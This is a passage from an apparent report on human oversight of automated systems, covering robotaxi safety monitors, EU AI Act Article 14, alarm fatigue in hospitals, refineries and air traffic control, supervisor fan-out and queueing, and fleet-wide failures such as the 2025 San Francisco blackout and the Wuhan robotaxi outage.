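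A related idea is to hand the task back to the person from time to time. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, in *Effects of Shifts in the Level of Automation on Operator Performance*, discuss this as adaptive automation, which shifts work between person and machine to keep the benefits of automation while limiting over-reliance. In a car, the driver could steer by hand for a few minutes every half hour. This would preserve some skill and attention, but many buyers pay for the system so they don't have to steer.

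### Safety monitors in robotaxis

Robotaxi companies usually begin with an employee in the car, either behind the wheel or in the passenger seat. A monitor in the passenger seat may be able to stop the car but usually cannot steer it, so the third premise holds only partly. Employees can also become complacent, as the Uber operator in Tempe did.

The monitor protects passengers and other road users during testing but makes the car's own safety harder to measure, so a crash-free record with monitors is weak evidence for removing them. Suppose a fleet drives a million miles with monitors and has no crashes. At 95% confidence, the crash rate of car and monitor together is below about three per million miles. If the monitors prevent 90% of crashes, the cars alone could crash up to 30 times per million miles, or once every 33,000 miles.

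A log of the monitor's interventions can reveal faults in the machine, but it is hard to interpret. Bloomberg's *NHTSA Raises Issue of Tesla FSD Failing at Rail Crossings* (2025) reports several mishaps at rail crossings, including one in which a test rider in a Tesla robotaxi said in a July 2025 video that an employee in the front seat had to intervene. A single case like this can reveal a fault but not how often it occurs. Totals can also mislead, because a nervous monitor intervenes when the car would have coped and an inattentive one fails to intervene when the car needs help. Engineers can replay each intervention in simulation to estimate what would have happened without it, and they should also search the recordings for mistakes that the monitor let pass.

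### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law makes human oversight a design requirement for high-risk AI systems. Under Article 14 of the AI Act, a provider must design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the supervisor must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and detect malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on its output
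- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

Amendments in 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by certain EU safety laws. Article 14 does not apply directly to cars or drones, which have their own legislation, but future EU rules for them must take its requirements into account.

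Article 14 does more to help supervisors recognize problems and intervene than to keep them watching. Telling supervisors about automation bias is useful, but the San Antonio driver had two specific warnings within 30 seconds and still looked away. The article also sets no minimum detection rate or maximum reaction time, so regulators and standards bodies will have to decide how well a supervisor must perform before oversight counts as effective.

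## Alarm fatigue

A supervisor who does other work while a machine runs depends on its alarms. If most of them need no action, the supervisor may respond more slowly or less often, or may switch the alarms off, a problem called alarm fatigue. The best measurements come from outside robotics, from hospitals and process plants such as refineries, where people have long had to respond to automatic monitors all day.

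### Four reasons an alarm gets no response

Suppose the warehouse robot sends its supervisor an alarm whenever something blocks its path, and the supervisor doesn't respond to an important one. Alarm fatigue is only one possible explanation.

| Explanation | What happened | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm fatigue | After hundreds of alarms for reflections on the floor, the supervisor barely notices the sound | Fewer useless alarms |
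| Lapse of attention | On a quiet night with no earlier alarms, the supervisor's mind wandered | Shorter shifts, a more noticeable alarm |
| Alarm flood | A power dip set off 60 alarms in five minutes, and the important one was far down the list | Grouping and ranking the alarms |
| Reasoned discounting | The supervisor knew that about one such alarm in 100 is real, and finished a more urgent job first | A more accurate monitor, or a quicker way to check |

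Alarm fatigue is hard to distinguish from a reasoned decision to discount alarms, because both lead to late and missing responses. The person who hears an alarm faces the same tradeoff as the person who sets its trip point. If one alarm in 100 is real, responding is worthwhile only when a missed hazard does more than 99 times as much harm as a wasted check. When hazards are rare, most alarms can be false even if the monitor is accurate, so an ignored alarm does not prove that the supervisor was careless. If the alarm becomes more reliable, a supervisor who was deliberately discounting it should immediately respond more often, while one who has stopped noticing it may not.

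### Hospital monitors

Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, stored every alarm and signal from the monitors of 461 adults in intensive care over 31 days. The monitors produced about 2.56 million alarms. Roughly 382,000 of these were audible, which is 187 per bed per day. Nurse researchers checked 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms by hand and found that 88.8% were false.

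At that rate, a nurse with two patients hears about 187 alarms in a 12-hour shift. Spending two minutes on each would take more than six hours, so nurses have to discount some alarms whether or not they are tired of them.

Other studies give very different figures, partly because they count different things. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites research in which 70.8% of alarms were valid and only 15.3% were false. But a valid alarm can be useless, for example when a patient's oxygen level dips and recovers within seconds. *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* cites studies in which more than 80% of alarms needed no clinical action. This figure is probably more relevant to alarm fatigue, since a nurse who finds nothing to do at the bedside has wasted the trip whether the alarm was valid or false.

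The most direct evidence that useless alarms slow people down comes from a 2015 study by Christopher Bonafide and colleagues, who filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours. Nurses responded more slowly to an alarm when they had received more alarms that needed no action in the previous two hours. This fits alarm fatigue, but a busy shift could cause both the extra alarms and the slow responses. Nurses may also have responded slowly because they reasoned that a monitor with a loose sensor was probably wrong again.

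Delayed responses to alarms can be fatal. *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* cites 566 alarm-related deaths reported by the US Food and Drug Administration. Alarm-related deaths are a broader category than deaths from alarm fatigue, because they can also involve a monitor that someone set wrongly or that never sounded.

### Milford Haven and alarm floods

On 24 July 1994, an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, injured 26 people. A lightning storm had disturbed the plant that morning. A valve then stuck shut while the control system showed it as open. Liquid built up and overflowed into the flare system, where a pipe broke and released about 20 tonnes of flammable hydrocarbons.

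HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* describes a barrage of alarms throughout the five hours before the explosion. The regulator's investigation found that the two operators faced 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes, or one every 2.4 seconds. Even if they had split the alarms evenly, each operator would have had less than five seconds to read, understand and act on each one. This was an alarm flood rather than alarm fatigue, because fresh, attentive operators who trusted every alarm would also have failed.

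The accident led HSE to produce guidance on alarms, according to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*. The best-known guide is Publication 191 from EEMUA, an association of companies that use industrial equipment. ABB dates the guide's first edition to 1999, and EEMUA (2024) has since published a fourth.

The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) sets out the usual targets. On average, an operator should get about one alarm every ten minutes, because it takes roughly that long to assess a problem, correct it and see the measurement recover. An alarm flood begins when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. A plant should spend less than 1% of its time in flood. At the end, the Milford Haven operators were receiving 250 alarms per ten minutes, 25 times the flood threshold.

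Many plants have been far from these targets. The figures below come from the Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011).

| | EEMUA target | Oil and gas | Petrochemicals | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms per day | 144 | 1,200 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| Peak alarms in ten minutes | 10 | 220 | 180 | 350 |
| Alarms permanently on | 9 | 50 | 100 | 65 |
| Share rated high priority | 5% | 35% | 35% | 35% |

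The measurements are old and come from Matrikon, a software company with a commercial interest in alarm management. But a more favourable study, *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (Reising and Montgomery, 2005), surveyed 37 operator consoles in refining and petrochemicals and still found that only about a third achieved the recommended average alarm rate.

A plant can have both alarm fatigue and alarm floods. At the Longford gas plant in Australia, where explosions killed two people in 1998, operators received 300 to 400 alarms a day and got into the habit of ignoring them. During one incident they received 8,500, at about 12 a minute, and had little choice but to ignore them.

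In *Alarm Management in the Maritime Industry*, Schliemann-Haug (2024) studied 15 ships and surveyed 65 of their watchkeeping officers. According to the foreword, alarm fatigue comes from the many separate alarm requirements that are combined on one ship. Each requirement may be reasonable by itself, but the same few people have to answer all the resulting alarms.

### Acting on alarms and trusting silence

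A person can depend on an alarm by acting when it sounds (compliance) and by trusting that nothing is wrong when it is silent and getting on with other work (reliance). In theory, false alarms reduce compliance and misses reduce reliance.

In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) had 39 student pilots fly a simulated drone. The pilots had to fly to targets and report on them, search the ground for other objects, and watch gauges for system failures. Three groups had an alarm for those failures. One alarm made no errors, one gave three false alarms and missed one failure, and one missed three failures and gave one false alarm. The researchers told the pilots which kind of error to expect and tracked their eye movements.

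| Alarm | Failures detected when busy | Average response time when busy | Time to first look at the gauges | Objects found when not busy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 11.5 s | 19 s | 89% |
| Perfect | 100% | 4.8 s | 4.5 s | 82% |
| Prone to false alarms | 42% | 23.3 s | 16 s | 75% |
| Prone to misses | 58% | 14.8 s | 4.0 s | 61% |

(The time to the first look runs from the alarm or, for pilots without one, from the failure itself.)

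When pilots were busy, those with either faulty alarm detected fewer failures than those with no alarm. When they were not busy, all four groups detected every failure. Pilots who expected false alarms took 16 s to look at the gauges and then about 7 s longer than the perfect-alarm group to decide. Pilots who expected misses looked within 4 s of an alarm, but in quiet periods they spent 18.6% of their time watching the gauges, compared with 5.7% for pilots with the perfect alarm. That left them less time to search the ground, although the differences in objects found could be due to chance.

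A deliberate choice to give the alarm less weight explains these results better than alarm fatigue does, though they are often cited as evidence of fatigue. The pilots knew in advance that the alarm would sometimes be wrong, and they had more important work to do. Three false alarms are also too few to wear anyone down. Responding late still hurt performance, since most of the alarms the pilots put off were real.

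In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) had 32 students keep a drifting target centred with a joystick while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. Over 80 trials, one alarm gave 32 false alarms and missed no failures, while another missed 32 failures and gave no false alarms. Students took an average of 1.91 s to report a failure with the alarm that gave false alarms, 0.88 s with the one that missed failures and 0.82 s with no alarm.

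False alarms also reduced reliance, which the theory had not predicted. The alarm that gave false alarms never missed a failure, so students using it could safely have ignored the gauge until the alarm sounded. Yet even before any alarm sounded, their tracking error averaged 243, compared with 98 to 131 for students with a perfect alarm or no alarm. Students whose alarm missed failures averaged 182, but the difference between 182 and 243 could be due to chance. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable that they damage trust in the whole device.

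One study concludes that false alarms do more damage than misses. That holds for its experiment, which scored both errors alike and let participants read the gauge themselves. The conclusion would be a poor guide for a robot whose supervisor cannot see the hazard, because nobody would catch what the monitor missed.

*Dual-Task Performance Consequences* describes another simulation, in which student pilots flew while a display warned them of nearby aircraft. As the alerts became more prone to false alarms, the pilots complied with them less but flew better. Ignoring an unreliable alarm can therefore free up attention, at least when checking it is optional.

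People do not discount unreliable alarms very efficiently, however. In a 1995 experiment, James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton had students perform a manual task while responding to alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About nine in ten students roughly matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability, answering about a quarter of them when 25% were true, for example. The rest tended to answer nearly all or nearly none.

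Probability matching, which means answering alarms at the rate they prove true, is rarely the best policy. If 25% of alarms are true, a person who answers a random quarter of them makes the right choice 62.5% of the time, while one who ignores them all is right 75% of the time. If missing a real alarm is much worse than a wasted check, the best policy is to answer every alarm. Matching would catch only a quarter of the real hazards and still waste effort on false alarms.

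### Why air traffic controllers kept responding

The strongest contrary evidence comes from working air traffic controllers, whose software sounds a conflict alert when it predicts that two aircraft will come too close. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined radar tracks around 497 such alerts at five US facilities and found that 47% of the alerts were false. The cry-wolf effect, in which frequent false alarms lead people to neglect true ones, "appeared to be absent". Controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore a true alert or respond late, and their aircraft did not lose separation more often.

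The proportion of false alarms cannot explain why the students' responses suffered in the laboratory while the controllers' apparently did not. In the 2006 experiment, 32 of the 72 alarms (44%) were false, and in the drone simulation the proportion was a third or less.

A better explanation is that the controllers did not depend on the alert. Watching aircraft is their main task, and they often changed an aircraft's path before the alert sounded. They can also check an alert quickly on a display they are already using, whereas the student pilots had to leave a more important task to look at gauges they had been ignoring. Controllers are also trained professionals who know that a missed conflict could kill hundreds of people. Since that is much worse than responding to a false alert, they have good reason to respond even when they doubt the alert.

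The study covered only five facilities, so it had only five false-alert rates to compare. Radar data also cannot distinguish a turn that a controller ordered because of the alert from one ordered for some other reason, which could hide a loss of compliance.

Other air traffic studies report even higher rates of nuisance alerts. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings at en-route facilities were nuisances. Their estimate relied partly on how often controllers responded to alerts, so it may count as nuisances some alerts that controllers wrongly ignored.

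In West African upper airspace, experts judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts over 11 months to be false, according to *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024). The paper warns that if false alerts share a sound with other alarms, controllers may ignore those alarms too. A finding of no effect at a 47% false-alert rate offers little reassurance about a system where the rate is above 99%.

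The comparison suggests that, for robots, it matters what the supervisor does between alarms. A supervisor who watches the robot and its surroundings resembles the controllers and may cope with many false alarms, while one who does other work until a buzzer sounds is more like the student pilots.

### Warnings and safeguards that people switch off

People who are tired of an alarm can often turn it off. *Nurses' Perceptions and Practices Toward Clinical Alarms* cites a US survey of more than 1,300 hospital staff in 2005 and 2006, in which 78% agreed that nuisance alarms reduce trust and lead clinicians to disable alarms inappropriately. This figure measures staff opinion, not how many alarms were off.

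The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety checked whether safety systems were switched on in 983 vehicles that owners had brought to dealerships for service. Front crash prevention was on in 93% of the vehicles that had it, but lane-departure warning or lane-keeping assistance was on in only 51%. Lane warnings can sound whenever a driver drifts over a line or changes lanes without signalling, which is usually not dangerous, so they are often nuisance alarms. Forward collision warnings sound much less often. Annoyance probably explains the gap, though some owners may simply value lane warnings less.

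Factory workers also disable tripwires. In a survey published in 2006 by the HVBG, then the federation of German industrial accident insurers, safety specialists estimated that about 37% of the protective devices on metalworking machines were disabled permanently or some of the time. The estimate covers devices disabled for any reason, such as to work faster or get a better view, so it does not show how many were disabled because of nuisance stops.

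Nuisance stops give people a motive to defeat a safeguard. If a machine stops falsely 20 times in an eight-hour shift and each restart takes two minutes, it loses 40 minutes, or about 8% of the shift. ISO 14119, the standard for interlocks on machine guards, therefore requires designers to consider what would motivate people to defeat a safeguard and to reduce that motivation.

A disabled safeguard is more dangerous than an ignored alarm because it protects nobody, including people who do not know it is off. The risk that workers will disable a safeguard also affects where its trip point should be set. Suppose a sensitive tripwire misses 1% of hazards while on, but workers disable it 37% of the time, and a less sensitive one misses 5% but stays on. The first leaves people unprotected from about 38% of hazards and the second from 5%.

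### What the remedies achieve

Removing useless alarms can reduce the load without solving the problem. The Energy Institute describes a petrochemical plant that averaged one alarm a minute. Its owner removed 25% of the alarms and changed another 15%, which cut the average rate by 26% and the number of permanently active alarms from 30 to eight. But the plant still averaged about 7.4 alarms per ten minutes, more than seven times the target.

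Stopping repeated alarms would have helped more. Nine alarms produced 85% of the activity at that plant, and one of them went off 921 times in a week. Silencing all nine would have left about 1.5 alarms per ten minutes, close to the target. But some of the nine may have been important, and engineers usually try to stop the repetition instead. If an alarm sounds at 80 °C and resets at 79.9 °C, a temperature that hovers around 80 °C triggers it repeatedly. Resetting only at 78 °C prevents most of these repeats. An operator can also "shelve" an alarm, which hides it for a limited time and then restores it automatically. Without the time limit, an alarm silenced during maintenance could stay silent for years.

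Hospitals have measured whether such efforts improve people's responses, with mixed results. In *Alarm fatigue mitigation through nurse empowerment*, the average response time after an intervention in two intensive care units rose from 1.8 s to 2.3 s in the children's unit and from 3.2 s to 4.7 s in the adult unit. The first change could easily be due to chance, and the evidence for the second was mixed. The analysis also excluded responses slower than 20 s, the ones that alarm fatigue would produce and that could harm a patient.

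Training has produced modest gains. *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management* reports that the share of nurses' responses that were effective rose from 38.9% to 46.9%. In *Improving nurses’ alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder*, nurses who used a reminder tool adjusted alarm limits to the patient more often, had fewer repeated alarms and responded faster than before. Reducing alarms at their source is more promising than speeding up responses, because it does not require nurses to keep trying harder.

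Graded alarms show how likely the hazard is, for example with a soft tone for "possible" and a loud one for "probable". Suppose 10 of 100 alarms are real. A graded system labels 10 of the 100 "probable", of which 7 are real, and the other 90 "possible", of which 3 are real. The table shows what happens if people respond to alarms about as often as the alarms are real, as most of Bliss's students did.

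| | Alarms answered | Real hazards caught |
|---|---|---|
| One kind of alarm, 10% real | 10 of 100 | 1 of 10 |
| "Probable", 70% real | 7 of 10 | 4.9 of 7 |
| "Possible", 3.3% real | 3 of 90 | 0.1 of 3 |

For the same number of responses, the graded system catches five times as many hazards, but half the hazards still go unanswered, including nearly all of those labelled "possible". Experiments have been less encouraging than this calculation. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences*, alerts with three levels did no better than alerts with two. Grading adds information only if the monitor can distinguish likely hazards from unlikely ones, and a busy person may not use the extra level.

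Replacing a warning with an automatic stop removes the need for a person to respond. Crash records suggest that this can greatly improve safety. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that forward collision warning alone cut front-to-rear crashes by 27%, while warning combined with automatic braking cut them by 50%. The cars and their drivers also differed in other ways, but the result is plausible because automatic brakes work even when the driver has stopped paying attention to warnings.

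If engineers connect an unreliable alarm directly to the brakes without improving the monitor, each nuisance alarm causes an unnecessary stop, and the people who used to ignore the alarm have a reason to disable the automatic stop.

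## One supervisor for many machines

A supervisor who only answers requests for help can serve more than one machine. Robotaxi companies depend on this. Their remote assistance staff answer a car's questions or suggest a path, but do not drive it continuously, so one employee can serve dozens of cars. But the help a car gets then depends on how many others need help at the same moment.

### How many machines one person can serve

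Robotics researchers call this number the fan-out. The usual estimate is

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Fan-out, the number of machines one person can supervise, equals neglect time divided by interaction time, plus 1. Neglect time is how long a machine can work before it needs attention, and interaction time is how long the person then spends on it. The 1 counts the machine the person is helping. A car that drives for 59 minutes and then needs one minute of help has a fan-out of 60.

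If each car makes one such request an hour, a fleet of 500 cars creates 500 minutes of work an hour, enough to occupy 8.3 people full time. At six requests an hour, the neglect time falls to 9 minutes and the fan-out to 10, so the fleet needs 50 people.

The estimate assumes that each request arrives just as the person finishes the last one. Real requests bunch together, and a person who was idle a minute ago can't use that minute to clear a later rush. If requests arrive at random and vary in length, the average wait for one person's help is

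wait = s × ρ / (1 − ρ)

where s is the average interaction time and ρ the share of time the person is busy. With one-minute requests, the wait is 1 minute at 50% busy, 4 minutes at 80% and 9 minutes at 90%. Large teams do better because a request can go to whoever is free, but their queues also grow before everyone is fully occupied. The table shows the standard queueing result for the 500 cars at one request an hour.

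| People on duty | Share of time busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Over 100% | Keeps growing |
| 9 | 93% | 68 s |
| 10 | 83% | 18 s |
| 12 | 69% | 3 s |

The calculation that makes 12 people look like plenty still assumes that cars request help independently of one another. Suppose a storm cuts every car's neglect time to 9 minutes, and each car stands still until it gets an answer. At first, requests arrive more than four times as fast as 12 people can answer them. After half an hour, about 370 of the 500 cars are waiting, and a new request takes about half an hour to reach the front of the queue. The backlog levels off only because stationary cars send no new requests.

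### The San Francisco blackout

Something similar happened to Waymo on Saturday 20 December 2025, when a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. The times below come from Waymo's filing to California's utilities commission (Waymo, 2026), the city's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), and Smart Cities Dive.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
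| 12:00 pm | The first traffic signals go dark. |
| 1:09 pm | The utility, PG&E, begins to see a significant outage. It peaks two hours later at about 130,000 customers. |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic. |
| About 3 pm | Waymo starts calling some cars back because its own facilities have lost power. |
| About 5 pm | Requests to remote staff rise far above their usual level, and answers slow down. |
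| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out. A stalled Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes. |
| 5:43 pm | Dispatchers call Waymo about a car blocking a fire crew on its way to a working fire. They are still on hold at 5:53. |
| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its ride service. |
| 6 to 8 pm | The city receives more reports of Waymo problems than at any other time that day. |

Waymo's software treats a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But cars sometimes sent remote staff a request to confirm that it was safe to go, and waited at the intersection for the answer. With so many signals out, requests spiked, a backlog formed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo then told its cars to pull over and park so it could return them to its depots in waves.

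Waymo had 829 cars in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. In more than 96% of these, the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest, staff had to fetch it. Waymo points out that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. A summary by SFCTA, the county transportation authority, mentions over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that is the number of stops, not cars. The count of successful crossings leaves out how long the cars waited first, so it could include a car that blocked an intersection for ten minutes.

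The city identified 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, stalled Waymo cars blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers, who were handling 40% more calls than on an average day, had to make 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders. These calls took two hours and 36 minutes in total, most of it on hold because the same event had filled the hotline's queue. One employee spent 53 minutes on the line.

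Waymo said in its filing that its cars met no notable problems in the first hours. The car at the substation at 2:20 pm is an exception, but one car doesn't show that the backlog had started by then. Suspending the service did not clear the streets quickly, presumably because the stuck cars stayed where they were and the others had to cross more dark signals to return. Mayor Daniel Lurie told reporters he had called Waymo's chief executive to get the cars off the road, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*.

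### Waymo's explanation and its critics

Waymo called the event a novel challenge. It had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when its fleet was small, and said it was now adapting them to its current scale. It told the commission that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue that new rules should address.

Waymo's account of a backlog fits the evidence better than the lost mobile connection that several experts first suspected, since almost all the stopped cars eventually drove on. Koopman, who reconstructed the Cruise crash, also doubted that the cars' software had failed and called the event an "operational management failure" (Fortune, 2025). Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, argued that the event was not unusual, because California often loses power. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*,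 Koopman and Cummings both argue that companies should face extra permit conditions once their fleets pass a certain size. The city similarly asked for emergency plans that grow with the fleet.

The most useful criticism comes from the legal scholar Smith, who suggests in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that poor systems for ranking and assigning requests can cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone would. Some robotaxis were blocking others, and if car A blocks car B, answering B first wastes the agent's time. Smith was speculating about the cause, but Waymo later told the city that it had created a triage system, which suggests that there was room for improvement.

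### When a cautious rule trips across a fleet

"If unsure, stop and ask" is a sensible rule for one car. The car waits only a few seconds if someone answers promptly, and on an ordinary day someone does, because few cars meet a dark traffic signal at the same time. The blackout triggered the rule in hundreds of cars at once. The cars all relied on the same group of people for help, so the outage was a common-cause failure, and each car that stopped made traffic worse for the rest. Testing one car at one dark signal would not have revealed the problem.

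Hiring enough people for the worst hour is expensive. The invented fleet would have to pay 50 people or more when 12 are enough on most days. Reducing the number of requests is cheaper, and Waymo has done that by sending one message to all the cars in an area instead of answering each car separately. It can now mark a region as being in a blackout, so cars there no longer need to request help with dark traffic signals, as its director of product management explained in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026).

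This is a good remedy for blackouts, but it removes a second check on each crossing. Waymo has not published how often remote staff told a car to wait, so outsiders can't tell how useful that check was. The remedy would also help less after an earthquake, when one street might be clear and the next full of rubble, so each car would need a different answer.

Waymo's other change is an alert that sounds when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. This tripwire monitors the queue rather than the car, and it should work even if nobody has marked the region yet. It has to lead to action quickly, because half of the final backlog in the invented fleet builds up in about six minutes. Waymo took roughly 55 minutes from the rise in requests to suspending its service. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, described a broader version in a letter to Senator Edward Markey. It monitors how busy its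 remote staff are and can make fewer cars available, add staff or move work to another centre.

A time limit on each request would help too. A car that has waited 30 seconds could look for a place to pull over, even if nobody has noticed the surge. But the fallback has to work in heavy traffic, where a car boxed in at an intersection may have nowhere to go.

### How many remote staff there are

In February 2026, US Senator Markey asked seven companies about their remote staff. Waymo gave the most detailed figures, which also appear in its *Advice, not control* (2026). It had about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. About half the agents were in the United States and half in the Philippines.

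That ratio is almost the same as the table's 12 people for 500 cars. If agents are busy 70% of the time, each car can take up about one minute of an agent's time per hour. Not every car is on the road at once, so the real allowance is somewhat larger. According to Waymo's letter, an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, and the cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before the answer arrives. But a Saturday like 20 December would barely change a yearly average, so the average is a poor guide to the worst hour.

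Waymo treats its exact operator-to-vehicle ratio as confidential and declined to give it at a city hearing in March. According to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, all seven companies also refused to disclose how often their staff help the cars. Without the number of requests, outsiders cannot calculate the fan-out or judge how large a surge the staff could handle. Waymo says that requests per mile have fallen as its software has improved. If so, the same number of agents can serve more cars on a normal day, but with a larger fleet, more cars will need help at once when something goes wrong.

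How many machines one person can supervise also depends on the type of help they give. Tesla lets its staff drive a stuck car remotely at up to 10 mph as a last resort. This can free a car when advice alone would not, but it occupies one person for as long as the drive takes. Most of the other companies rule out remote driving.

### Network delay

Markey's office compared the one-way signal delays between cars and remote staff. The last column shows how far a car travels at 50 km/h during its longest listed delay.

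| Company | Typical delay | Worst case | Distance at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms | 6.9 m |
| Waymo, US staff | 150 ms | Not given | 2.1 m |
| Waymo, overseas staff | 250 ms | Not given | 3.5 m |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not given | 2.8 m |
| Motional | 300 ms to staff, 80 ms back | Not given | 4.2 m |
| Zoox | Not given | 333 ms | 4.6 m |

Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. The senator's report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 ms can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that no study has set a limit for remote assistance. The report makes too much of these differences in delay. A quarter of a second makes no noticeable difference to a car waiting at a dark traffic signal, and the remote worker takes far longer than that to think. In Cruise's 2023 crash, remote staff connected within five seconds and were still too late.

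A remote agent's advice can be out of date by the time it reaches the car. A cyclist riding at 5 m/s moves 2.5 m during a 0.5 s signal round trip, but 25 m if the agent also takes 4.5 s to decide. The car therefore has to check any advice against what its sensors detect now, and the companies say that their cars reject unsafe suggestions. But in a case investigated by the NTSB, a Waymo car passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended after a remote agent gave the car incorrect information. A check for obstacles might not have caught this, because the road beside a stopped school bus can be clear.

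### When the link fails for every car

A car that loses its connection completely has to manage without help. Interiano (2026) writes in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that Aurora's trucks would pull safely off the freeway, and Waymo, Zoox, Motional and Nuro describe similar responses. This is sound for one vehicle, but if the network fails for a whole city, every vehicle does it at the same time.

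This may be what happened in Wuhan, China, on the evening of 31 March 2026, when robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads across the city. A traffic police officer said at least 100 cars had stopped, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* describes a passenger whose car stopped on an elevated ring road, turning a 20-minute trip into one of nearly two hours. Nobody answered his calls to customer service, and after half an hour a recorded message cited a "network issue". He could open the doors but stayed inside because of the fast traffic. Police reported no injuries, though videos showed that other vehicles had hit some of the stopped cars.

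Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought a broken link between the cars and Baidu's servers was a more likely cause than a fault in the driving software. Analysts quoted by TechNode (2026) suggested that the cars had carried out a "safe stop" whose designers may not have planned for a large-scale failure. Both explanations are plausible but unconfirmed. According to the Chinese trade outlet FintecDaily, Baidu had still not published the cause when some service resumed in the outer districts in August.

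A fleet that stops on the road also creates a queue for recovery crews. If each car takes 15 minutes and four crews share the work, clearing 100 cars takes more than six hours. The last cars stand in traffic long enough that a rear-end crash becomes a serious risk.

China suspended new robotaxi authorisations some weeks later and had lifted the suspension by late July, according to Gioino (2026) and San Vicente (2026), in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*. A draft national standard completed in June would require the driving system to handle an unstable connection or failed remote assistance by itself, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. The principle is right, but its effect depends on what counts as handling the problem, since a car that stops in its lane has arguably done so.

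Military boats have had the same trouble. Marine Link's *Starlink Outage Exposes Pentagon’s Growing Reliance on SpaceX* (2026) reports that a worldwide outage of the Starlink satellite network in August 2025 left two dozen unmanned US Navy boats adrift off California for almost an hour. Tests that April had already shown that Starlink struggled to carry the data for several boats and drones at once. So data can queue on the network just as requests can queue for staff, and a link that works well in a trial with one vehicle may slow down with twenty.

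### Drones and factory vehicles

Waiting is a bigger problem for drones, because hovering drains the battery. Suppose one operator supervises 20 drones, each of which needs a minute of attention every 20 minutes. The fan-out formula gives exactly 20. If the authorities close the airspace and all 20 drones need new instructions, the operator reaches the last one after 19 minutes. With 12 minutes of spare charge each, seven drones run low before their turn and have to fly home or land by themselves. Recalling every drone with a single command would avoid the wait, but would bring them all back to the same landing area at once.

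Switching between machines also takes time that the simple formula leaves out, because the operator has to work out what each one is doing. In a 2008 simulation study of drone operators, Cummings and Paul Mitchell found that including the time drones spent waiting for attention cut their estimate of how many drones one person could handle by up to 67%, mainly because operators failed to notice that a drone needed them. This is relevant to the FAA's Part 108 proposal, which would make it easier for one person to oversee several drones.

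The European Union's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) sets no maximum number of autonomous vehicles per supervisor in factories and warehouses. But it requires the supervisor to be able to see a vehicle and its working area, which limits how fast one person can restart a fleet. If a power dip stops 50 vehicles and the supervisor must look at each one for 30 seconds before it restarts, the last one waits 25 minutes.

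The regulation bans vehicles from running without an active supervisory function, so a failed server could also stop every vehicle in the building, much as a failed link may have stopped the cars in Wuhan. A stationary vehicle is rarely dangerous inside a warehouse, so this is usually a reasonable tradeoff for never running unsupervised. The same rule would be a poor one for vehicles on public roads, which the regulation does not cover.
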